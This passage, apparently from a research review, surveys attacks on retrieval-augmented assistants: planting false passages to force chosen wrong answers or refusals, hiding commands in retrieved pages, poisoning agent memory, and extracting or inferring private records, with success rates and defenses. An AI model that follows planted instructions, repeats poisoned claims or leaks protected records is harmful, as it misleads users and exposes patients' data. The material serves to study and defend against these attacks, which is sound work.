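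The questions came from the public datasets Natural Questions (real Google searches), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and MS MARCO (Bing searches). With PaLM 2, a Google model that is no longer available, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. With GPT-4, the rates were 97%, 93% and 92%. Knowing the retriever's parameters hardly helped the attacker, because the rates were already so high without them.

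Those models are now of historical interest, but the setup still matters because later tests copied it. The Natural Questions corpus has about 2.7 million passages, so five more are a negligible share of it. But the system retrieved only five passages per question, and on average 4.8 of them came from the attacker, so the model had almost nothing else to base its answer on. When the system retrieved more than five, the extra passages were genuine and the attack succeeded less often.

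The comparison attacks show how much success depends on the retriever finding the planted passages and on those passages supporting the wrong answer. In one attack, the retriever selected the planted passages every time, but they did not support the wrong answer, and the attack succeeded for only 3% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset. In another, the passages made the false claim, but the retriever found only about half of them, and the attack succeeded for 69% of questions.

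### When an answer counts as a success

Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the reply, even if the reply rejected it. When people checked the replies by hand, the attack success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 92%, so the method seemed good enough.

Poisoning works less well when the model is given both true and false passages. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one passage per question instead of five, then checked whether each reply contained the attacker's answer and whether it endorsed that answer. On HotpotQA, 60 of 100 replies from Llama-3-8B, a small open model, contained the attacker's answer, but a judge model found that only 35 endorsed it and could not decide about another 9. On Natural Questions, 64 replies contained the attacker's answer, and the judge found that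 42 endorsed it. People also checked a sample of replies and agreed with the judge on 64 of the 69 for which it gave a definite verdict on endorsement.

Without any planted passage, 17 of the 100 HotpotQA replies contained the answer the attacker wanted, and only 46 of the 60 apparent successes were new. A success rate therefore means little unless the researchers also report how often the same answer appears without an attack.

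With five planted passages, the number of replies containing the attacker's answer rose to 96 on HotpotQA and 92 on Natural Questions. Dahal and Xiong then removed the planted passages and put them back one at a time. In all 96 HotpotQA cases and 91 of the 92 Natural Questions cases, at least one passage produced the attacker's answer by itself, so a defender who finds four of the five may gain nothing.

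They also tried passages meant to mislead the model only in combination with true ones, but this rarely worked. Out of 311 questions, 27 produced the attacker's answer, and only 7 of those answers depended on the combination. With a larger Llama model, none did.

### Newer models

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested newer models against a weaker attacker, who could add only one passage of at most 100 words. The attacker knew the question and the correct answer but had no access to the retriever, the model or the other documents. The tests used 100 questions per dataset, all of which the system had answered correctly before the attack.

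They compared five attacks. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates for the four that rely on false claims. It omits the fifth because that attack works more like a direct instruction to the model.

| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68–89% | 73–94% | 61–86% |
| GPT-4o | 33–55% | 44–67% | 25–41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55–82% | 66–91% | 40–80% |
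| GPT-5.5 | 38–76% | 44–91% | 29–69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 48–60% | 46–49% | 35–48% |

The small Mistral model did worst overall, but newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable than the older GPT-4o to all four attacks on every dataset. GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.2 against three of the attacks, but the fourth, CorruptRAG, succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 91% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 57% against GPT-4o. The models' ranking therefore depended partly on the attack used.

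These rates are probably too high, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted a model as fooled whenever its reply contained the wrong answer, even if the reply explained why that answer was false. The test also predates the current flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those models may do better, but the GPT-5.2 results are a reason to test them rather than assume so.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models and found Claude markedly more resistant than the rest, especially to attacks meant to produce a particular wrong answer.

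### How many true passages compete

The same benchmark provides the best evidence on how much the rest of the corpus affects an attack's success. Zhang and colleagues ran 13 published attacks on five datasets, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers from five retrieved passages. They then repeated the tests after adding 5 or 30 true passages for each question. The table shows the success rates for PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG.

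| Attack | Dataset | Original corpus | 5 true passages added | 30 true passages added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG | HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| PoisonedRAG | MS MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG | Natural Questions | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG | HotpotQA | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| CorruptRAG | MS MARCO | 96% | 66% | 44% |

PoisonedRAG's 62% on Natural Questions is well below the 97% originally reported. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to their use of a different language model, but they also chose new questions and had a model judge the answers.

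The added passages helped in part by pushing the planted ones out of the top five results. After the researchers added five true passages for each question in the Natural Questions dataset, about half of the retrieved passages still came from the PoisonedRAG attacker, but the attack succeeded for only 11% of questions. CorruptRAG's passages made up a slightly smaller share of the results, yet that attack succeeded for 50% of questions. An attack's success therefore depends on how the model responds to false passages as well as how many it receives.

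Retrieving more passages has the same effect only if the extra ones contain the right answer. In the original Natural Questions corpus, most questions had only one correct passage among the top five, and retrieving more brought in mostly irrelevant text. In *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026), the system retrieved 50 passages per question, of which the attacker had planted at most five. With GPT-3.5-turbo and no defense, the attack still succeeded for 67% of the Natural Questions, 87% of the HotpotQA questions and 64% of the MS MARCO questions. Accuracy fell from 74–82% to 13–33%.

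The enlarged corpora probably make the attacks look weaker than they would be in practice. GPT-4o-mini wrote the added passages to support the right answer and match the question closely, which ordinary documents seldom do. The web may have hundreds of pages that give the right answer about a well-known fact, but a clinic may have only one page with its Saturday hours, a situation closer to the original corpora. The model also cannot check those hours against what it learned in training, as it often can with answers to trivia questions.

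### Refusals instead of wrong answers

Some attackers want the assistant to stop answering. In tests of this attack, the planted passages succeed if the system replies with something like "I don't know" to a question it could otherwise answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks of this kind on known questions. The attacks succeeded for 59 to 87% of the questions on the original Natural Questions corpus. Adding five true passages per question reduced the success rates to between 1 and 5%, lower than for either attack in the table above.

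A refusal is easier to notice than a false answer, and the user can look elsewhere. It can still do harm if the question is urgent, such as a request for a helpline number. These attacks are difficult to measure because the refusals they cause are hard to tell from ordinary ones.

This problem affects the benchmark's results for conversations. Zhang and colleagues split each question into several turns and rewrote the last one before searching. For three of the attacks, the retriever found almost none of the planted passages. Yet the reported success rates were 20 to 30% for GPT-4o-mini and 69 to 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Passages that the models never received cannot have caused the refusals counted as successes. More likely, the search failed to find the answer and Claude's refusals were correct. Without a refusal rate for the same conversations before the attack, readers can learn almost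 nothing about poisoning from these figures.

### From one question to a whole topic

In PoisonedRAG, the attacker prepares passages for one known question. An attacker who wants to influence every answer about a vaccine or a company cannot list all the questions people will ask. Xu and colleagues classify the attacks in 31 of the 64 attack papers as targeting many unknown questions or records. Some of these attacks try to extract private records, so fewer than 31 papers describe attempts to change answers across a topic.

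One version tries to make the system refuse any question that contains a certain phrase, such as a company's name. Zhang and colleagues tested three such attacks, in which the attacker knows the retriever's parameters but not the users' questions. One attack, which selects its own trigger phrase, succeeded for 99% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, but a real user might never type that phrase. The other two attacks, which use a phrase fixed beforehand, succeeded for 35% and 0% of the questions, less often than their inventors had reported.

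Much of the shortfall is due to how the system ranked passages. When the researchers used dot product instead of cosine similarity, the rate rose from 35 to 81% for one attack and from 0 to 97% for the other. The original figures could therefore mislead a developer whose system ranks passages differently.

Other attacks try to change the opinion an assistant expresses. *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents one that targets opinions across a topic. A shift in opinion is harder to score than a wrong name or date, because someone has to judge which way an answer leans, and people may disagree about what a balanced answer is. Zhang and colleagues left such attacks out of their benchmark because the results depend so heavily on the topic. Attacks can also have aims other than changing facts or opinions. According to *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language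 Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), the SafeRAG benchmark includes "soft ads" among its four kinds of attack.

Only one of the survey's 15 evaluation papers focuses on attacks with such broad targets. The evidence is therefore much stronger for attacks on one question than for attempts to shift a whole topic, which could affect far more people.

### Getting a document into the corpus

In most of these experiments, researchers put the passages straight into the database, which a real attacker would first have to find a way to do. Zou and colleagues suggest editing Wikipedia, publishing fake news or using an insider at a company. They cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. They did not test whether such edits would survive long enough for a RAG system to copy them.

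The risk can depend heavily on whether a planted page gets into the corpus. If an attack works for 60% of questions once its page is in the corpus, but only one planted page in ten gets in, its overall success rate is 6%. The chance of getting in is high for an assistant that searches the open web and low for one that uses 40 leaflets approved by a clinic's staff. It is in between for an assistant that uses a shared folder every employee can edit.

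*Confundo* (2026) argues that existing attacks matter far less in practice than their reported success rates suggest, and points out that real systems first cut documents into passages. A cut could split a planted text and make it less effective. However, Zhurekbay and colleagues kept their planted texts to 100 words, short enough to fit in a single passage in many systems.

The attacker must also predict what people will ask, though the exact wording matters little. When Zhang and colleagues paraphrased the Natural Questions before searching, PoisonedRAG's success rate stayed at 62%. The rate fell to 44% when the question came over several turns, because the rewritten search query retrieved fewer of the planted passages. It fell to 11% in single-question tests of a system that searches only when needed.

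These tests are also limited because researchers keep using the same questions. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested their defense on the PoisonedRAG collection of 100 closed-ended questions from each dataset, with five planted passages per question. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, also used PoisonedRAG's questions and corpora, and retrieved five passages per question. Reusing the questions makes results easier to compare, but many of the studies that seem to confirm one another share the same 300 questions and the same assumption, generous to the attacker, that planted passages can fill the whole context.

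### Misinformation that nobody planted for the test

Ordinary false information on the web is more common than targeted attacks. A rumor or an out-of-date page can also mislead an assistant, but it usually wasn't written with a RAG system in mind, so it may match the user's question poorly. Many accurate pages may also outnumber it. But a popular false claim can appear on hundreds of sites, far more than the five passages in a typical experiment.

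The poisoning tests cannot show which of these effects is larger. The closest evidence is a PoisonedRAG comparison in which the retriever found only about half of the false passages and the attack still succeeded for 69% of the questions. However, PoisonedRAG used five passages written specifically for each question, all supporting the same wrong answer, and real misinformation is rarely targeted so precisely.

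Zhang and colleagues mention RAGuard, a 2025 fact-checking dataset, as a test of misleading search results rather than deliberate attacks. Its title asks whether retrieval can be "worse than zero-shot", meaning worse than having the model answer without any documents. That is the right comparison for natural misinformation, because if an assistant answers correctly from memory but wrongly after searching, the search has done harm even though nobody attacked the system.

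### Health and questionnaire assistants

Papers on poisoning often mention medicine as a reason for concern. Edemacu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks which disease HIV normally causes and is told "syphilis" instead of "AIDS". But their experiments used the three general datasets, so the example doesn't show how a medical assistant would respond.

None of the experiments above used a questionnaire assistant, and the survey's account of attacks on the corpus mentions neither questionnaire assistants nor mental-health assistants. The experiments' success rates should not be applied to a PHQ-9 chatbot, because it depends on retrieval in a different way. HopeBot, for example, does not retrieve the questionnaire's items, and a false document in its corpus could not change the scoring arithmetic.

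A false passage could change how the chatbot explains an item, and so change the person's answer. Suppose the chatbot said that "several days" means at least a week. Someone who had slept badly on four days might then answer "not at all", and their total would be one point too low. The usual measure of attack success would not count this as a success, because the chatbot's reply contains no wrong name or date. To detect the effect, researchers would have to compare people's scores with and without the false passage.

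Two of the usual assumptions in these tests fit a questionnaire especially well. The items are published, so an attacker knows in advance what the chatbot will ask about, and a small corpus may contain only one true passage on each item. The attacker's main difficulty is getting a document into the corpus, as long as a few people control the documents and check what they add.

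## Laboratory tests of instructions hidden in retrieved text

In indirect prompt injection, a retrieved document contains a command to the model. Researchers test for it by checking whether the model did something that neither the user nor the developer asked for, such as promoting a product or abandoning the question. In poisoning tests, they check whether the model gave the wrong answer the attacker chose.

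### Why a model can mistake a document for an order

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, write the model's task as

Y = g(S ‖ C₁ ‖ C₂ ‖ … ‖ Cₙ)

Here S is the instruction, C₁ to Cₙ are the retrieved texts, ‖ means joining texts end to end, g is the language model and Y is its output. The model receives one string, and nothing in the format forces it to follow the labels that separate the instruction from the documents. Ordinary software can avoid this problem. For example, a database can receive a patient's name separately from its commands and never run any part of the name as a command.

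An assistant can't tell from grammar alone whether to follow an instruction in a retrieved document. The right response depends on who wrote the instruction and whom it addresses, and the assistant has to infer both. A clinic's leaflet may tell readers to call an ambulance if they have chest pain, and the assistant should pass this advice on rather than call one itself. But if a user asks for help with a form "following the instructions on page 2", the assistant should follow them.

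Adding true passages worked well against poisoning but helps less against hidden commands, because a command to ignore the user's question makes no false claim for them to correct. At most, the extra passages might push the command out of the search results. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) adds that a filter that checks only the user's messages will miss a command in a document, and that one such document can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

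### The first demonstrations and the first benchmark

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of the attack. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's search assistant Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, on code-completion tools, and on applications they had built themselves. They sorted the possible results into six groups: theft of information, fraud, unauthorized access to systems, the spread of malware, manipulated content, and loss of service. They observed that an attacker may not need to plan every step, because a model given only a goal could work out some of them itself. Their worked examples show that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed.

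In *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), Yi, Kiciman and colleagues used a benchmark called BIPIA to measure how often such attacks succeed. Its five tasks are answering questions about emails, web pages, tables and code, and summarizing news articles. The researchers wrote 250 malicious instructions, 150 for the text tasks and 100 for code, and kept half for testing. They inserted each test instruction at three places in each document, which produced 86,250 test prompts.

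All 25 models followed some of the instructions. The average success rate was about 12%, but GPT-4, the most capable model tested, had the highest rate at 31%, followed by GPT-3.5-turbo at 26%. The attack's success rate correlated with a model's general ability, as rated by users of a public comparison site, with a coefficient of 0.64. Yi and colleagues suggest that better models were better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

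The finding attracted attention because it implied that progress would make the problem worse, but it depends heavily on two models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo. Without them, the correlation in the published figures is only about 0.40. The code tasks also showed no correlation, and in those tasks GPT-4 identified some of the harmful code and refused to comply.

GPT-4 obeyed the planted instruction in 39% of the summaries but in only 15% of the answers about emails. Yi and colleagues think the order of the text may explain some of the difference, because the document came last in the summary tasks but before the user's question in the question-answering tasks. They suggest that models obey planted instructions because they have trouble telling information from instructions and have not learned to ignore instructions in outside content. The models tested are now several generations old, so the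 rates are mainly of historical interest.

### When the system must first find the text

The BIPIA benchmark put the planted instruction straight into the model's context, so it didn't test retrieval. Retrieval matters because adding a command to a document changes how well the document matches a search.

In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in a simulated shopping assistant built on Amazon product data. They took a product that the reranker had placed tenth, too low to reach the model, and edited its description with one of seven published attacks. An attack succeeded if the assistant then included the product in its three recommendations. In one condition, they guaranteed the edited product a place among the ten candidates sent to the reranker. In the other, the system searched the whole collection again. The table averages the results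 for two retrievers, each tested on 200 searches.

| Type of attack | Search skipped | Search included |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed command (one attack) | 44% | 15% |
| Text refined by a language model (three attacks) | 54% | 47% |
| Text refined using the model's parameters (three attacks) | 2% | 1% |
| All seven | 30% | 23% |

The fixed command lost most of its effect because it made the product description a poorer match for the search. With BM25, the edited product stayed among the top ten candidates in 50.5% of searches, reached the answering model in 15.5% and was recommended in 12%. Once the text reached the model, it succeeded 77% of the time (12 divided by 15.5), compared with 63% when the search was skipped. The protection came entirely from the steps before the model, which had not become any more resistant.

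Search does not always protect against these attacks, though. One of the three attacks refined by a language model did slightly better when the search was included, because its text matched the shoppers' queries more closely. The reranker could also help the attacker, because it was a language model that read the planted text. In a separate comparison without a new search, letting it reorder the ten candidates raised the attacks' success rate by 16.5 points on average.

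The right correction for retrieval ranged from a two-thirds reduction to an increase, depending on the attack, so it would be a mistake to cut every published rate by a quarter. Yin and colleagues also tested only one small model, Qwen3-8B, which they chose partly because it was known to be vulnerable. In addition, a persuasive product description may get a product recommended without containing any instructions.

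Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, tested commands more directly. Their benchmark, OpenRAG-Soc, contains 6,200 pages in the style of social media, with instructions embedded in five ways. The system processed the pages, retrieved passages and wrote an answer, using open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Without defenses, the models followed the planted instruction in 24.9% of cases on average, with rates from 9.6% to 34.0% depending on how it was embedded. With all defenses on, the average fell to 4.7%.

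Even the undefended models had apparently been told not to obey anything in the retrieved text, so that instruction was not enough on its own. Of the attacks that still worked with every defense in place, about half used sentences in the page's visible text, so removing hidden text cannot solve the whole problem.

The researchers repeated the test with 2,350 pages from real blogs, product manuals and forums. Without defenses, the rate was similar, at 22.7%, and rose to 28.9% when they adapted the instructions to the system. With all defenses in place, the rates were 4.3% and 5.4%. Guo and Wei did not run a version that skipped the search, so these figures do not show how many attacks failed because the retriever missed the page.

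### Tests that mix commands with false content

Some studies use the word "injection" for documents that mainly misinform. De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) describe the subject of *Rag 'n Roll* as indirect prompt manipulation, but the documents they planted contain false answers, not commands. Their study is still useful because they tested a whole application, built with the popular toolkit LangChain, on 119 questions and more than 3,000 harmless documents.

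Under most attacks, the system gave the attacker's answer at most about 40% of the time, or about 60% counting answers that contained both the true and the false claim. Getting a document ranked higher did not reliably change the answer, and the developers' settings made little difference. One reranker made the attacks less successful but halved the system's performance on ordinary questions. Combining the most promising settings and using GPT-4 as the model nearly eliminated the mixed answers but left the number of plainly false ones about the same.

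The medical benchmark *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) also mixes the two attacks. The researchers placed altered medical guidance among the documents and asked models for clinical recommendations. Much of this guidance misstates evidence instead of giving the model instructions. A poisoned document was always in the context, so the test measures harm after such a document has been retrieved. In a separate check, ordinary retrievers ranked the poisoned document in the top three, but they had only ten documents to choose from.

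MPIB's main contribution is to measure an attack's success separately from the harm it does. Each tested model answered 64 questions with poisoned documents. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 4, where 2 means the answer could mislead and 3 means it could cause serious harm.

| Model | Moderate harm or worse | Serious harm or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-70B | 81.2% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.4% | 37.5% |
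| Qwen-2.5-72B | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.6% | 0% |

Llama and Qwen scored similarly on the first measure, but Llama gave almost five times as many seriously harmful answers. Meditron, a model trained specifically for medicine, did worst of the five. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in July 2026 as a limited extra check. Neither gave a seriously harmful answer, but with 64 questions the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

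The judge's scores may be unreliable. The judge classified 81.2% of GPT-5.5's answers as refusals and 40.6% as at least moderately harmful, so it must have classified at least a fifth as both. Lee and colleagues also counted an answer as harmful whenever the judge's output was unreadable. Leaving out those cases reduces the rate of serious harm for the medical model MedGemma-27B from 26.6% to 3.1%.

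### How far current models have improved

The newest models resist injection much better than GPT-4 did, but the results depend on the task and how many times the attacker can try. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, tests by the security firm Gray Swan in late 2025 found that a single strong attack got past Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 went as high as 92%.

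If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, and at least one of a hundred about 99% of the time. The measured rates grew more slowly, which suggests that the model consistently resisted some attacks and was weak against others. Even when single attempts rarely succeed, there can therefore be a group of cases in which a persistent attacker will usually succeed.

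The news sites VentureBeat and The Decoder reported the following results for Anthropic's 2026 models from the company's system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
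| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

Opus 4.6 was safe from prompt injection in one setting, but attacks usually succeeded in another, so a claim that a model "resists prompt injection" means little unless it specifies the setting.

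Opus 5 also stopped every attack in 129 scenarios in which it operated a web browser. This is a strong result, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is better evidence of progress because it compares the two models on the same test. The earlier figures for Opus 4.5 may come from a different set of attacks, so they are a poor baseline for measuring the improvement.

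Less detail is available about OpenAI's models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that GPT-5.6 had become better at resisting injections typed by the user, but that its results on indirect injections meant that safety depended on the permissions and controls around the model. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes that model as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a developer deciding what to let the model do would also need to know how often injections succeed.

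Attack success rates differ widely between companies' models. Wizwand's leaderboard page *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists rates of 10.7% for Opus 4.6, 16.6% for Kimi K2.5, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.8% for GLM-5 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the LivePI benchmark in May 2026. The highest and lowest rates both belong to leading commercial models, so the link BIPIA found between ability and vulnerability no longer describes the field well. How a company trains its models against injection probably matters more than their general ability.

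Most of these 2026 tests involved agents that write code, browse the web or operate a computer. An assistant that answers questions from a few approved leaflets gives an attacker far fewer openings, but it may run on a cheaper, weaker model than Opus 5. Its developer and users therefore can't infer its risk from a flagship model's results.

### When the assistant can act

An injected instruction can mislead the user of an assistant that only writes answers, but the user may notice. If the assistant can also send messages or change records, the harm may be done before anyone reads the output. At the clinic, the same planted command might cause an assistant that only answers questions to give an odd reply, but cause one that manages the calendar to cancel an appointment. The attack could have the same success rate in both cases.

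Greshake and colleagues described the more serious possibilities in 2023. A hidden instruction could make an assistant that reads email, has access to private data and can send messages pass that data to an outsider. The assistant could also forward the instruction to other people's assistants, spreading the attack like a computer worm. Wang and colleagues mention a related problem in Slack AI, a workplace assistant that searched public and private messages together.

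Agents also read more untrusted text. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic RAG, points out that each new search is another chance to encounter a planted instruction, which may then change the agent's plan or make it use a tool the user never asked for. If each search had an independent 2% chance of returning a page with such an instruction, ten searches would carry a risk of about 18%. The agent may also choose its next search based on what it has just read, so one bad page can lead it to others.

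### When the assistant remembers

An injected instruction normally stops working when the conversation ends, unless the system retrieves the same page again. Greshake and colleagues warned that an assistant with memory could carry the instruction into later conversations if it copied it into its stored notes. They noted that a ChatGPT add-on could already save conversations together with the documents retrieved in them.

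In later experiments, records planted in an agent's memory affected its subsequent retrieval, plans or actions. A survey by Xu and colleagues describes three such attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, and classifies them as poisoning because the harmful record is in place before the system retrieves it. The distinction between poisoning and injection is less clear here, since an injected instruction that the model follows can become a false record that it relies on later.

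These experiments show that the effect can outlast the session in which it began. They provide less evidence of how long it would last in a product, where users correct the assistant, new notes compete with old ones and developers change the model.

An intake assistant that remembers patients between visits would be exposed to this problem. A stored note that a patient had already answered the PHQ-9's sleep item could lead the assistant to skip it at the next visit, which might make the total up to three points too low. Deleting the page that caused the note would not help, because the note is stored separately in the assistant's memory. The clinic would have to find every note written after the assistant read the page, which it could do only if the system had recorded each note's source.

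## Tests of whether private documents leak

An assistant may need a private document to answer a question well, even when the person asking must not see it. Suppose a receptionist asks the clinic's assistant when to book a patient whose record says she has panic attacks in crowded waiting rooms. The assistant can properly use the record to suggest the first appointment of the day, but giving the reason would disclose what the record says. The security survey by Xu and colleagues calls such content protected knowledge, which can be used to produce an answer but can appear in it only as far as the rules permit. Unless the system enforces those rules, the model may repeat anything in its context.

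Researchers measure three kinds of leak. In membership inference, an attacker learns whether a record is in the corpus. In targeted extraction, the attacker recovers a chosen record or kind of record. In aggregate extraction, the attacker recovers as much of the corpus as possible. The attackers in the tests below could only ask questions and read the answers, but hidden instructions have also caused products in use to leak data.

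### Learning whether a record is in the corpus

If a clinic treats only depression, learning that it holds someone's record reveals something about their health. Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a system holds a particular document. In *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack on three collections of scientific and medical documents. From each collection, they picked 1,000 documents that the system could search and 1,000 that it could not. The attacker had the text of every document and asked the system 30 questions about each.

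The attack's AUC ranged from 0.93 to 0.995 across four small open models. AUC is the probability that the attack scores a random document from the corpus higher than a random one from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of outside documents, the attack found between 26% and 91% of those in the corpus. With Llama-3.1-8B and the medical collection NFCorpus, it found 51%, and a newer attack, *E-MIA* (2026), found 99.8%.

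Even an accurate attack can be wrong about many of the people it flags when few of those checked have records in the database. If an attacker checks 1,000 people of whom 10 are patients, a 1% false-alarm rate flags about 10 of the other 990, so about half of the people flagged are not patients. The attacker also needs the text of the record beforehand. Completed questionnaires look much alike, which probably makes them harder to identify than scientific papers.

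### Recovering chosen records

In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested targeted extraction on 200,000 doctor-patient conversations from HealthCareMagic and 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron. They asked 250 questions per corpus, and the system retrieved two documents for each question. With GPT-3.5-turbo, they recovered 148 conversations about the diseases they targeted and 205 pieces of personal information from the emails.

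The test used models that are now old, and its targets were broad, since any conversation about the chosen disease or any contact detail of the right kind counted. The test does not measure how often an attacker could obtain a specific patient's record, which would worry a clinic more.

The same study found that retrieval can make a model repeat less of its training data. GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small model whose training data included the Enron emails, revealed 245 email addresses from them across 5,000 prompts. When the system also retrieved medical conversations or Wikipedia text, the model revealed 2. With a protective instruction instead of retrieval, it revealed 252. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on its training data when it has other text to draw on.

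When the corpus itself held personal details, however, retrieval reduced leaks from the training data but added leaks from the corpus. With a second email collection as the corpus, the model revealed 17 phone numbers from its training data, compared with 27 without retrieval, and another 65 from the corpus.

### Recovering as much as possible

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six published attacks on four corpora, including HealthCareMagic and Enron. The benchmark, KE-Bench, measures retrieval separately from what the model then repeats. Its retrieval score is the number of different records retrieved divided by the number of all retrievals, including repeats. Averaged over the four corpora, the attacks scored between 11.7% and 60.9% without defenses, and an improved version of one reached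 71.8%.

If 200 questions each retrieved two records, a score of 61% would mean that the attacker reached 244 different records (61% of 400). The share of the corpus this represents depends on the size of the corpus. It would be about 0.2% of a corpus of 100,000 records, but about 81% of the records at a clinic with 300.

No defense stopped all six attacks. Requiring a minimum similarity between question and passage cut the highest score from 60.9% to 24.0%, but another attack's score rose from 24.5% to 31.3%, possibly because the threshold removed repeated retrievals. A stricter threshold stopped almost everything but also made the system miss many passages that ordinary users needed. Telling the model to summarize its sources sharply reduced copying, though a summary can still reveal a private fact.

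### Why leakage figures cannot be ranked

An AUC of 0.99, 148 recovered conversations and a retrieval score of 61% cannot be converted to a common scale. Even studies that measure the same outcome differ too much to compare. According to Qi and colleagues, earlier extraction tests used from 1,000 sampled records to all 500,000 Enron emails, and retrieved 2 to 20 documents per question.

A low figure can also mean that the attack was weak. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 papers on RAG defenses. In one experiment with clinical notes, the attack's text-recovery score was only 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1 without any defense, so there was almost nothing to prevent. The attacker could ask only one question in 51 of the papers, and could adapt later questions to earlier answers in only 11. The most common test data were Natural Questions, HotpotQA and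 MS MARCO, which contain little private information. Although 92% of the papers report better protection, their results are therefore weak evidence that the defenses would work in a clinic.

### Checking permission before the search

Suppose the clinic's assistant can search completed PHQ-9 forms. A nurse is allowed to see the forms of her own two patients, who scored 7 and 12, but not the form of a colleague's patient, who scored 20. She knows that the clinic saw three patients today and asks the assistant for their average score.

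| When the system checks permission | Scores in the context | Average given | What the nurse can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 7 and 12 | 9.5 | Nothing new |
| After the model has written its answer | 7, 12 and 20 | 13 | The third patient scored 20 |

In the first case, the third form never enters the context, so the model cannot reveal it however the nurse phrases her question. In the second case, a filter on the finished answer finds no name or copied text to remove, but the average still reveals the third score. Three scores with an average of 13 add up to 39, and subtracting the other two scores, 7 and 12, leaves 20, which indicates severe depression.

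In a test on 192 documents, Liu and colleagues showed that output filters are a weak defense. A filter that removed phrases matching the source ended word-for-word copying of 20-token passages. But an attacker who could ask three questions and adapt them to the replies still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B.

Some systems instead remove forbidden passages after the search but before the model receives them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this as insufficient alone, because the database has already returned the record and only the filter keeps it from the model. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which checking passages only after fetching them exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of basic queries. In another study, checks inside the database reduced leaks between customers from 0.2% of queries to none in 1,000 queries. The true rate could be as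 high as about 0.3%, but the check no longer depends on the model's behavior.

Such checks need accurate labels showing who may see each passage, and a change of policy can mean relabeling the whole corpus. Keeping restricted records in a separate index isolates them better but duplicates data. Using AI to judge permission is a poor substitute so far. The filter in *ARBITER* (2025) was right 85% of the time, and Liu and colleagues report that it did slightly worse than a simple fixed filter. If an assistant does not need to search people's answers, the developer can keep them out of the corpus, as HopeBot's developer did.

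Someone who can copy the index can bypass the permission checks on searches. Software can partly reconstruct a text from its embedding, and some indexes keep the embedding of a deleted record until the operator rebuilds them. A clinic that deletes a patient's form on request may therefore still hold an embedding from which part of the form can be recovered.

### Redaction

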